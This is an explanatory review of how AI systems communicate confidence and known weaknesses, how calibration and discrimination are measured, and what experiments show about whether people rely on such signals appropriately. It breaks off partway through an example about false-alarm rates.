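# AI systems that tell users about their uncertainty and risks, and whether users act on it

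## What a system can tell its user about its own limits

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. Software marks a patch on a scan and a doctor makes the diagnosis; a chatbot drafts an answer and the user decides whether to use it. All of these systems make mistakes, so designers often add a percentage, a caution or a reason to help people judge the advice. They hope people will follow good advice and double-check bad advice. Researchers in human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines, have long studied whether people do this, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

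A hospital might use a tool that labels each chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A doctor, who can see the same X-ray, decides what to do for the patient.

### Four kinds of message

The hospital could show the doctor a confidence figure for a single image, such as "pneumonia, 62% sure". "Sure" is shorthand for a probability that the software computes or that a chatbot writes out in words.

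It could also warn the doctor of a known weak spot: "often wrong on blurred images". That describes a kind of case. It comes from testing, where someone counted the errors on blurred images and found more of them than elsewhere. The doctor then has a little work to do, namely noticing that the image on the screen is blurred. (Software could detect the blur and show the warning only then.)

An explanation gives a reason for the system's answer, such as "because of this shadow", and may include a coloured patch over the part of the image that most influenced the output. It doesn't estimate how likely the answer is to be right.

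The fourth message, a hazard location, has no good equivalent in radiology, so the example comes from the doctor's drive home, when the car's display shows "crash-prone road ahead". The 62% and the warning about blurred images are facts about the X-ray tool, and both would disappear if its maker built a perfect version. The hazard warning is about the road, so slowing down there makes sense however well the car's software works.

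People easily confuse these messages, especially when the wording is vague. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter in the company's guide for designers of AI products, gives two example notices from an imaginary running app. The chapter advises against "Be careful on your evening run", which could be about the app, the park or the runner. It recommends a notice warning that it is after 6pm and that the app's route recommendations "don't include street light data", so the runner knows what the app lacks and can find out whether the path is lit.

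Google PAIR classes confidence figures as "explanations", alongside reasons. It is better to keep the two apart, because one can be right when the other is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation, and vice versa. The X-ray tool might correctly report pneumonia but highlight a harmless rib, or it might highlight a real shadow but report pneumonia when the shadow is an old scar.

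### Calibration and discrimination

We can judge a tool's confidence figures by their calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if they match how often the tool is right, so that, for example, it is right on about 70% of the images where it shows 70%. They discriminate if right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones. Both properties have standard formulas, but simple counts are enough to show why a doctor needs both.

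Suppose the tool shows 70% confidence on every image and gets 70 out of every 100 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help users decide which images to look at again, because the 30 wrong readings have the same score as the 70 right ones.

Suppose a second tool also gets 70 out of 100 images right, but shows 90% on half of them and 50% on the other half. It gets 45 of the first 50 right and 25 of the other 50, so it is perfectly calibrated too. A doctor with time to recheck 50 images can choose the ones marked 50%, which include 25 of the tool's 30 errors. With the tool that always shows 70%, the doctor would have to pick 50 images at random, and those would include about 15 errors.

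A tool can also separate reliable readings from unreliable ones but show inflated numbers. Suppose the rival tool shows 99% and 90% instead of 90% and 50%, for the same readings as before. It still sorts the readings into the same two piles, so its discrimination is unchanged, but the numbers are much too high. A doctor who has used the tool for a year may have learned to distrust a reading marked 90%, but a new colleague who takes the number at face value will accept a pile of readings of which half are wrong.

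One of Google PAIR's sample messages for a plant-identification app reads, "This app categorizes images with 80% confidence on average." This may set a sensible general expectation, but it doesn't tell users how likely the app is to be right about the particular leaf they are holding.

### Reliance, and why trust is a poor stand-in for it

Reliance is the observable behaviour of following the system's output. Overreliance is following output that is incorrect, and underreliance is rejecting output that is correct. Appropriate reliance is following correct output and rejecting incorrect output.

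To measure this, most experimenters ask people to decide twice, once before seeing the system's advice and once after. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of their 22 studies. The informative cases are those in which the person and the system start out disagreeing and one of them is right:

| Doctor's first reading | Tool's reading | What the doctor then does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
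| Wrong | Right | Switches to the tool's reading | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first reading | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the tool's reading | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first reading | Appropriate reliance |

When the user and the tool agree from the start, it is much harder to tell whether the user relied on the tool. A doctor who had already diagnosed pneumonia before seeing the tool's matching output is counted as following the tool without having relied on it. *Why not both?* (2023), an experiment on confidence and explanations, found that in 29% of the trials where participant and model agreed, participants rated their own reliance on the model below 3 on a seven-point scale, having mostly gone with their own intuition. Researchers have not settled how to treat such cases. In the review, ten studies use measures that count them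 and ten use measures that leave them out.

Cruder measures are common too. Eight of the 22 studies report how often people agreed with the system, and eight report how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure depends on whether the system was right. If the X-ray tool is right 90% of the time, a doctor who accepts all its answers will score 100% on agreement and 90% on accuracy without spotting any errors.

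Almost all the participants in these experiments knew far less about the task than the doctor in the X-ray example does. In 20 of the 22 studies they were laypeople, often crowd workers recruited online. Seven studies also used a simulated AI system.

Many studies use questionnaires to ask doctors whether they trust a tool, but trust doesn't fully determine whether they rely on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they hold that it "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". A doctor may trust the tool but have no time to open it, or may distrust it but follow its advice at the end of a long shift because rejecting its advice is more work.

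People's trust in a system doesn't always match how much they rely on it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In *Why not both?*, participants' trust ratings were about 5.5% higher on the trials where they switched to the model's answer, while their reliance ratings were about 33% higher. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students thought teaching staff were more credible than AI but turned to the AI more because it was socially easier to ask. Interviews are weak evidence of how common this is, but it is plausible that students would avoid asking a professor a basic question.

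Confusing the two measures has also made the literature harder to interpret. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments that both set out to measure the effect of explanations on "trust". Lai and Tan counted how often people followed the machine's prediction and found an increase. Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale and found no effect. These results seem contradictory but may not be, because only the first experiment measured what people did, while the second measured how they felt.

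Lee and See use "calibration" differently, to mean the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust. A doctor can trust a tool far too much or far too little even when the tool's confidence figures are perfectly calibrated.

### What studies record

A message about a system's limits is useful only if it could change what the user does. Google PAIR asks what anyone should do when a system is 85.8% certain rather than 87%. That difference probably wouldn't change what a user does.

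A doctor using the X-ray tool can agree with its reading, check it or override it. Checking means getting evidence that doesn't come from the tool, such as a further scan or a colleague's opinion. Overriding means signing a report that contradicts the reading. When the machine acts by itself, as a self-steering car does, overriding means taking over the controls, and researchers can time how long that takes. After a warning about a dangerous road, the driver may only need to slow down, which researchers can see in a speed log. If the answer is a number, such as a price estimate, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice. Someone who starts at 200, sees a suggestion of 300 and ends at 250 has moved halfway.

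It is hard to observe whether users check what a chatbot tells them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 real chatbot exchanges. "Accepting" meant carrying on, "checking" meant asking for a source or confirmation, and "challenging" meant disputing the answer. When users were replying to a checkable claim, 28.7% of replies checked or challenged it. The odds of checking rather than accepting were only about 1.1 times as high when the answer expressed uncertainty. This is a correlation, and the logs miss any checking done outside the chat. The study also counts "Are you sure?" as checking, although the same system that made the claim answers that question.

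### Automation bias

Concern about whether people can supervise automated systems predates modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and flight decks where engineers had automated the routine work and left a human operator to watch for trouble. The company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is working. When hardly anything happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot monitor it effectively for more than about half an hour. Automatic control can also mask a growing fault by compensating for it, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Lee and See describe a case of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when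 the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Psychologists call one well-studied form of overreliance automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), who studied it with professional pilots in airline-style cockpits, define it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, an X-ray tool marks nothing and the doctor misses an obvious pneumonia. In a commission error, the tool outputs "pneumonia" and the doctor treats it although the image shows otherwise. Lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* made a commission error when they submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented, and a federal court sanctioned them.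 *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists harms ranging from false legal accusations to death.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, shows how strongly people can rely on an automated aid even after being warned that it can be wrong. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching a map and some gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the gauges in view showed the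 correct information.

These students underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%. Judged by a questionnaire, they would have seemed mildly sceptical and in little danger of overreliance. Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error, nor did training students that they must verify the aid's directives or printing "Verify" next to each one. Only training that described automation bias helped, and it reduced only commission errors, from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. Students pressing buttons for course credit have little at stake, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a hospital. The printed prompt's failure isn't very surprising, because "Verify" appeared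 beside every directive, right or wrong, and so couldn't help students tell which ones to doubt. The tool that shows 70% on every X-ray has the same problem.

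## Tests without users: how systems estimate their uncertainty and how accurate the estimates are

The X-ray tools in the previous section make the same number of mistakes and differ only in their confidence figures. Engineers can test such figures without users by running a system on questions with known answers, recording the confidence figure for each output, and comparing the figures with the results.

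### Scoring the estimates

Most papers measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual recipe. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. Then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

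ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total number of answers.

Suppose a system gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and ten at 60%, of which six are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. Some papers would write this as 10%.

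*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system can get a perfect ECE of zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, as the X-ray tool that always shows 70% does. So researchers also report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often that bet would win, with ties counting as half a win. Guessing at random gives 0.5, and a system whose right answers all have higher confidence than its wrong ones scores 1.

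The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01, while a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81. Statisticians call it a proper scoring rule because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

Here are all three measures for the X-ray tools, each of which reads 70 of 100 images correctly:

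| Confidence shown | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every image | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on half, 50% on half | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 99% on half, 90% on half | 0.245 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) splits the Brier score into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability error. Uncertainty depends only on how often the tool is right, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between images with high and low confidence. It is zero for the tool that always shows 70% and 0.04 for the others. Reliability error measures miscalibration. It is 0.084 for the tool with inflated figures and zero for the others.

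*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of getting a confidence figure from language models. Their ECEs were too close to tell apart (0.036, 0.037 and 0.043), though the comparison is a bit rough because the ECEs come from different sets of questions. Yet agreement among repeated answers had more than double the resolution of the models' stated confidence. An engineer who looked only at ECE would have had no reason to prefer agreement.

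*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view and calls AUROC less useful for deployment, because it ignores whether confidence scores match how often the system is right. That criticism is fair for someone who sees a single answer and has to decide whether to act on it. But the doctor with time to recheck 50 of 100 images mainly needs to know which 50 the system is most likely to have got wrong.

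### Classifiers: correcting and averaging probabilities

A classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, as the X-ray tool does. A neural network classifier computes a raw score for each label. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the software displays the largest as its confidence. If the raw scores are 4 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "no pneumonia", the software displays about 98% confidence in pneumonia.

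This arithmetic does not ensure that 98% of such readings are right. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than older designs but worse calibrated, and usually overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for an old five-layer design. Guo and colleagues suggest that training causes this by continuing to raise confidence even after the network labels nearly all its training images correctly. In one run, this later training cut the network's error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made its probabilities less well calibrated.

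Their remedy, temperature scaling, is to divide every raw score by the same number, T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and confidence in pneumonia falls from 98% to 88%. Engineers pick T by trying values on labelled examples that the network did not see in training. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It changed none of the network's answers, because the largest score stays the largest after division.

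Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, T, so it can't correct every tool. The tool that shows 99% or 90% should show 90% or 50%, but with only two labels, no value of T turns 90% into 50%. Temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of such a tool's images unchanged, so it doesn't improve the tool's discrimination. Histogram binning, an older method, would fix this tool. It groups past readings into bins by the figure shown, then replaces each figure with the share of readings in its bin that were right. In Guo and colleagues' image tests, however, temperature scaling usually did better than binning.

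Ensembles instead estimate uncertainty from disagreement among networks. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their probabilities. If five networks give pneumonia 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 30%, the average is 68%. A hospital using only the first network would see 95% and have no sign that the image was difficult. Ten networks need ten times the computing power of one, but Ovadia and colleagues found that five brought most of the benefit.

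### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, produces a list of possible answers. The user chooses how often the list must contain the right answer, a rate called coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version.

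Suppose the X-ray tool chooses among several diagnoses, and the hospital wants 90% coverage and has 99 past images with confirmed diagnoses that the tool didn't see in training. For each image, engineers compute a score equal to one minus the probability the tool gave to the confirmed diagnosis. A score near 1 means the tool was badly wrong. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90 as the threshold.

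If the threshold is 0.80, the list for a new image contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. For an image with pneumonia at 62%, heart failure at 25%, cancer at 8% and "normal" at 5%, the doctor would see "pneumonia or heart failure".

The new patient's true diagnosis has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new patient is just like the earlier ones, this score is equally likely to land in any of 100 places when we rank it with the 99 old scores. In 90 of those places it doesn't exceed the threshold, so the true diagnosis is on the list. The probability of coverage is therefore at least 90%, and Angelopoulos and Bates show that it is at most 1/(99 + 1) higher, or 91%. This holds even if the tool's probabilities are inaccurate.

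The guarantee does require exchangeability, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains as the condition that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Angelopoulos and Bates make the slightly stronger assumption that all the cases are independent draws from the same source, but *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states the guarantee for exchangeable cases in general. If the 99 old images came from adults and the new patient is a child, the counting argument fails.

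Coverage is also only an average over patients. A hospital could reach 90% overall by covering 95% of its common cases, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and only 45% of its rare ones. A list that meets the guarantee can also be useless. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, the method would still reach its coverage by returning long lists of random labels.

With a good score, harder images get longer lists, so a long list is itself a warning. *Classification with Reject Option* uses the length of the list to decide when software should decline to answer. A hospital could send an image to a second reader whenever its list has more than one diagnosis. Only experiments with people can show whether doctors decide better with a list than with a single answer.

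### Language models: token probabilities and repeated answers

A chatbot writes free text rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels, so it is less obvious what its confidence should refer to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts methods for estimating confidence into three groups: those that use the probability of the generated words, those that compare repeated answers, and those that ask the model to state its confidence.

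Language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each one. Villavicencio and colleagues combine these into one probability per word by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities and exponentiating the result. If the three pieces of "uncertainty" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the word's probability is about 0.74, and its uncertainty is 1 − 0.74 = 0.26.

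These figures take almost no extra computation because the model already produces them, but many commercial providers don't release them. Their weakness is that they measure how predictable the wording is, so a model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" could appear unsure of the capital of France.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that writes out its reasoning first has usually settled on an answer during that reasoning, so the words of the final answer all get high probabilities. On one set of factual questions, the model was right 63% of the time and its answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, which means that they averaged about 99%. These probabilities were far too high to take literally, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better than any of the other six methods compared, with an AUROC of 0.72.

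Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, get around the wording problem by asking the same question several times. Their method works like this:

1. Generate ten answers to the question.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can judge.
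3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out they are. If all ten answers share one meaning, the entropy is zero. If they split five and five, it is about 0.69, and with ten different meanings it is about 2.3.

In one example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answered "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D". Either answer looks plausible to a layperson, so the problem becomes apparent only when the model answers the question repeatedly. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats every different wording as a different answer.

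The grouping step sometimes goes wrong. For a question about when a television service launched, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so the method reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. More fundamentally, the method finds only arbitrary errors. If a model learned a common misconception in training and repeats it in every answer, semantic entropy is zero.

Farquhar and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, but agreement between answers still does well. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found it the most robust of the confidence signals it tested, but also noted that generating the extra answers is expensive.

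### Confidence stated as a number

The easiest method is to ask the chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConfidenceBench* with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

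Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each with a Brier score of 0.103. GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on its reasoning effort setting. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, came last with 0.367.

Random guessing among four options, with a stated confidence of 25%, would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. A worse score than the guesser's doesn't necessarily mean that a model's confidence figures are poorly calibrated. The X-ray tool that always shows 70% is perfectly calibrated and right far more often than the guesser, but it scores 0.21. The guesser scores better because it is predictably wrong. The expected score for perfectly calibrated figures can't exceed 0.25, the value for a coin flip. Flash-Lite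 scored 0.367, well above that limit, so its figures were far off, mainly because of overconfidence on the spatial and word-lookup questions.

Results on harder questions are much worse. Scale AI compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 45.9% correctly with a calibration error of 50 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.4% correctly with an error of 46 points, and GPT-5 Pro answered 31.6% correctly with an error of 49 points. Scale AI squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so its measure runs somewhat higher than ECE. Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from errors in the answer key. FutureHouse, an outside group, suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could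 be wrong.

Even so, a gap of about 50 points is too large for errors in the answer key alone to explain. The two models that led ConfidenceBench are among those with very large errors here, so calling a model "well calibrated" means little without saying which questions it was tested on. A user who has learned to trust a chatbot's 90% confidence on everyday questions could be badly misled by the same figure on a research problem.

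### Confidence stated in words

Most chatbot users never ask for a percentage, so they see only phrases like "I think" or "it is likely that", or no hedge at all. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this wording matches the model's internal uncertainty. The study estimated that uncertainty by generating 20 further answers and calculating the share that were consistent with the original claim. A second model rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. A claim's faithfulness score is one minus the gap between its decisiveness rating and the share of consistent answers. If a model states a date without hedging (1.0) but five of the 20 further answers are consistent with it (0.25), the claim scores 0.25.

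They tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and averaged the scores so that each level of internal confidence counted equally. On this scale, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and many wrote decisively even when their repeated answers to the same question disagreed. With the best simple prompt telling them to express uncertainty, chosen separately for each set of questions, the models averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. More elaborate prompts raised the scores further.

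A system can also do well on accuracy and badly on faithfulness, or the reverse. Two published methods for making confidence match accuracy made the wording much less faithful. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4o-Mini's faithfulness score fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and 0.21 with the other. Conversely, a model that always repeats the same false claim, and always sounds sure of it, gets a perfect faithfulness score.

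Models may use hedges consistently but in their own way, so that a user could learn what "perhaps" means from a particular chatbot. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence across sentences that contained it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with the same hedge.

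Within one kind of task, GPT-5's average error was tolerable, at 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different kind of task, the error rose to 0.26, so what a user learned from trivia questions, for example, wouldn't carry over to science questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was steadier, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges were all close together on the scale, so a reader could learn little from which one it used.

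Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task. Much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged sentences and sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader may therefore learn something from whether a chatbot hedged, but little from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

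### Predicting errors from internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internals can estimate its uncertainty without relying on its wording. They record the numbers inside the network while it produces an answer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to use those numbers to predict whether the answer is right. Training the probe does not change the language model.

Sarfati and colleagues built probes for a model that forecasts news events. The model's forecasts were right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and 44% of the time when it was 75%. The probe's estimates had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. For another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the errors were 0.054 for the probe and 0.287 for stated confidence.

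The forecasting result doesn't quite support the paper's title, which suggests that the models know more than they state. In that test, the probe and the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758). The probe had been trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the stated figures had not been corrected with any such data. Rescaling them with the same marked answers, much as temperature scaling does, might have closed most of the gap in calibration.

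Better evidence comes from tests in which the probe also separated correct from incorrect answers more accurately. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. On competition mathematics, a probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token probabilities. In those cases, the network's internal activity carried information about its errors that was not in its stated confidence or token probabilities, respectively.

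Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger version of the forecasting model answer without writing out any reasoning first. Its stated confidence was almost the same as before, so in this model the percentage barely depended on the written reasoning that readers may assume produced it.

### Training that rewards honest confidence

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is therefore the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and no lower for a confident error than for a tentative one.

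Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 20% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.04. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 90% earns 0.27.

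A model can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence to avoid the penalty. Doing so earns zero, while honest confidence in an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, which is always more. Other penalties can make the deliberately wrong answer the better choice. For example, a logarithmic penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, and an honest 50% answer earns about −0.19 on average, which is less than zero. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward, but it trains only the confidence attached to an answer the model has already given, so the model can't swap the answer for a worse one.

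The Brier penalty worked well on the kind of question that Damani and colleagues used for training. On factual questions, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for one trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On mathematics, the penalty reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

On six other sets of questions, the original model had an average ECE of 0.40. Ordinary training worsened it to 0.46, while training with the new reward reduced it to 0.21, still seven times the error on familiar questions.

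### Unfamiliar inputs

That drop in quality is typical. Temperature scaling, conformal prediction and probes are all fitted to past cases with known answers, and they carry over only to similar cases. Suppose the hospital buys a scanner that produces grainier images. The tool makes more mistakes on them, but T and the conformal threshold are still based on images from the old scanner. The display may go on showing 90% while accuracy falls to 60%, and the list with "90% coverage" may omit the correct diagnosis in far more than 10% of cases.

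Ovadia and colleagues measured calibration on test photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. With mild distortion, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. As the distortion grew, temperature scaling lost much of its benefit. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, the ECE for the worst quarter of the distortions was above 0.129 with temperature scaling, 0.164 with no correction and 0.053 with an ensemble. The calibration of ensembles worsened least, probably because networks that give the same answer for familiar images often give different answers for strange ones.

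Softmax divides 100% among the labels it has, even when an input fits none of them. An X-ray tool whose only labels are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" could give one of them 97% for an image of a knee. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, then gave them images that weren't digits. Most of the methods they tested still produced high confidence.

Language models show the same weakness. Sarfati and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.044 on questions like those in its training data but 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera news stories. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence also fell on the news questions, from 0.758 to 0.587. Farquhar and colleagues found that a detector trained on marked answers got worse when the topic changed. Semantic entropy needs no marked answers, so it avoids that problem, but a model can still give the same wrong answer to an unfamiliar question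 ten times.

The hospital can recalibrate the tool using confirmed diagnoses for images from the new scanner, but collecting them and recalibrating takes weeks or months. Until then, the confidence figures are least reliable on the images where the doctor most needs a warning. A notice that nobody has yet tested the tool on images from this scanner would be more useful than the percentage, and it doesn't require estimating a probability.

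## Theory: when a warning should change a decision

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula. If the formula is wrong and the analyst doesn't notice, they will lose 60 minutes of work later. Testing the formula on a few rows takes two minutes and always reveals any error, which the analyst can fix in negligible time. The chatbot states its confidence, and its figures are well calibrated.

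### When checking is worth the time

The test costs two minutes whether or not the formula is wrong. Skipping it costs 60 minutes, but only if the formula is wrong. So the analyst should test when

chance of error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of checking

Here testing is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 2 ÷ 60, or about 3.3%, which means the chatbot's confidence is below about 96.7%.

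| Stated confidence | Expected loss without a test | Cost of the test | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.2 minutes | 2 minutes | Use the formula |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Test it |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 2 minutes | Test it |

The analyst should start testing when confidence falls from 98% to 95%, but a much larger fall from 95% to 80% should change nothing, because the analyst should already be testing. An experimenter who finds that people ignored a drop in confidence therefore can't call them careless without knowing their threshold.

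The rule needs the true chance of error. If a chatbot shows 99% confidence in formulas that are right 90% of the time, the analyst will skip a two-minute test that would have saved six minutes on average.

Most real checks miss some errors. If the two-minute test reveals only half of them, the threshold drops to about 93.3%, and at 95% confidence the analyst should skip the test. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a paper on chains of AI agents that pass work to one another, gives a rule for choosing between a basic check and a better one that uses more resources. The better check is worthwhile if the value of the extra resources is no more than the loss from an error, times the chance of an error, times the extra share of errors the check catches. If a ten-minute test reveals every error, the extra eight minutes are worthwhile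 only when confidence is below about 73%.

Suppose the analyst can also discard the formula and write one by hand, which takes 20 minutes, and must do so if the formula fails the test. If the chance of error is p, using the formula untested loses 60p minutes on average, testing it takes 2 + 20p, and discarding it takes 20. The analyst should therefore use the formula when confidence is above 95%, discard it below 10%, and test it in between. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy has the same form when software can score an AI's reasoning with fewer resources than a reliable check needs. High scores should be accepted, low ones rejected, and those in the middle given the reliable check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds that an unreliable check has no value when neither of its possible results would change the decision.

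Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran AI models on six kinds of financial document work and calculated how much of the output a reviewer would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors to 1% of items. Without confidence figures, the reviewer would have to inspect everything, with no basis for choosing what to skip. When the models cited their sources and stated their confidence, the reviewer would have to inspect only the 49% of output with the lowest confidence, although the remaining errors exceeded the limit in three of 20 set-ups. No human reviewers took part, so this is the saving for someone who follows the figures exactly. The saving also depends on the task. On summaries of real company filings, the models' confidence barely separated right statements from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52).

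### Why most warnings about rare errors are false

Many systems show a warning on some outputs and nothing on the rest. Suppose the analyst's chatbot is wrong only 1% of the time. It shows a warning on 90% of its wrong formulas and, by mistake, on 5% of its right ones. Over 10,000 formulas, this gives:

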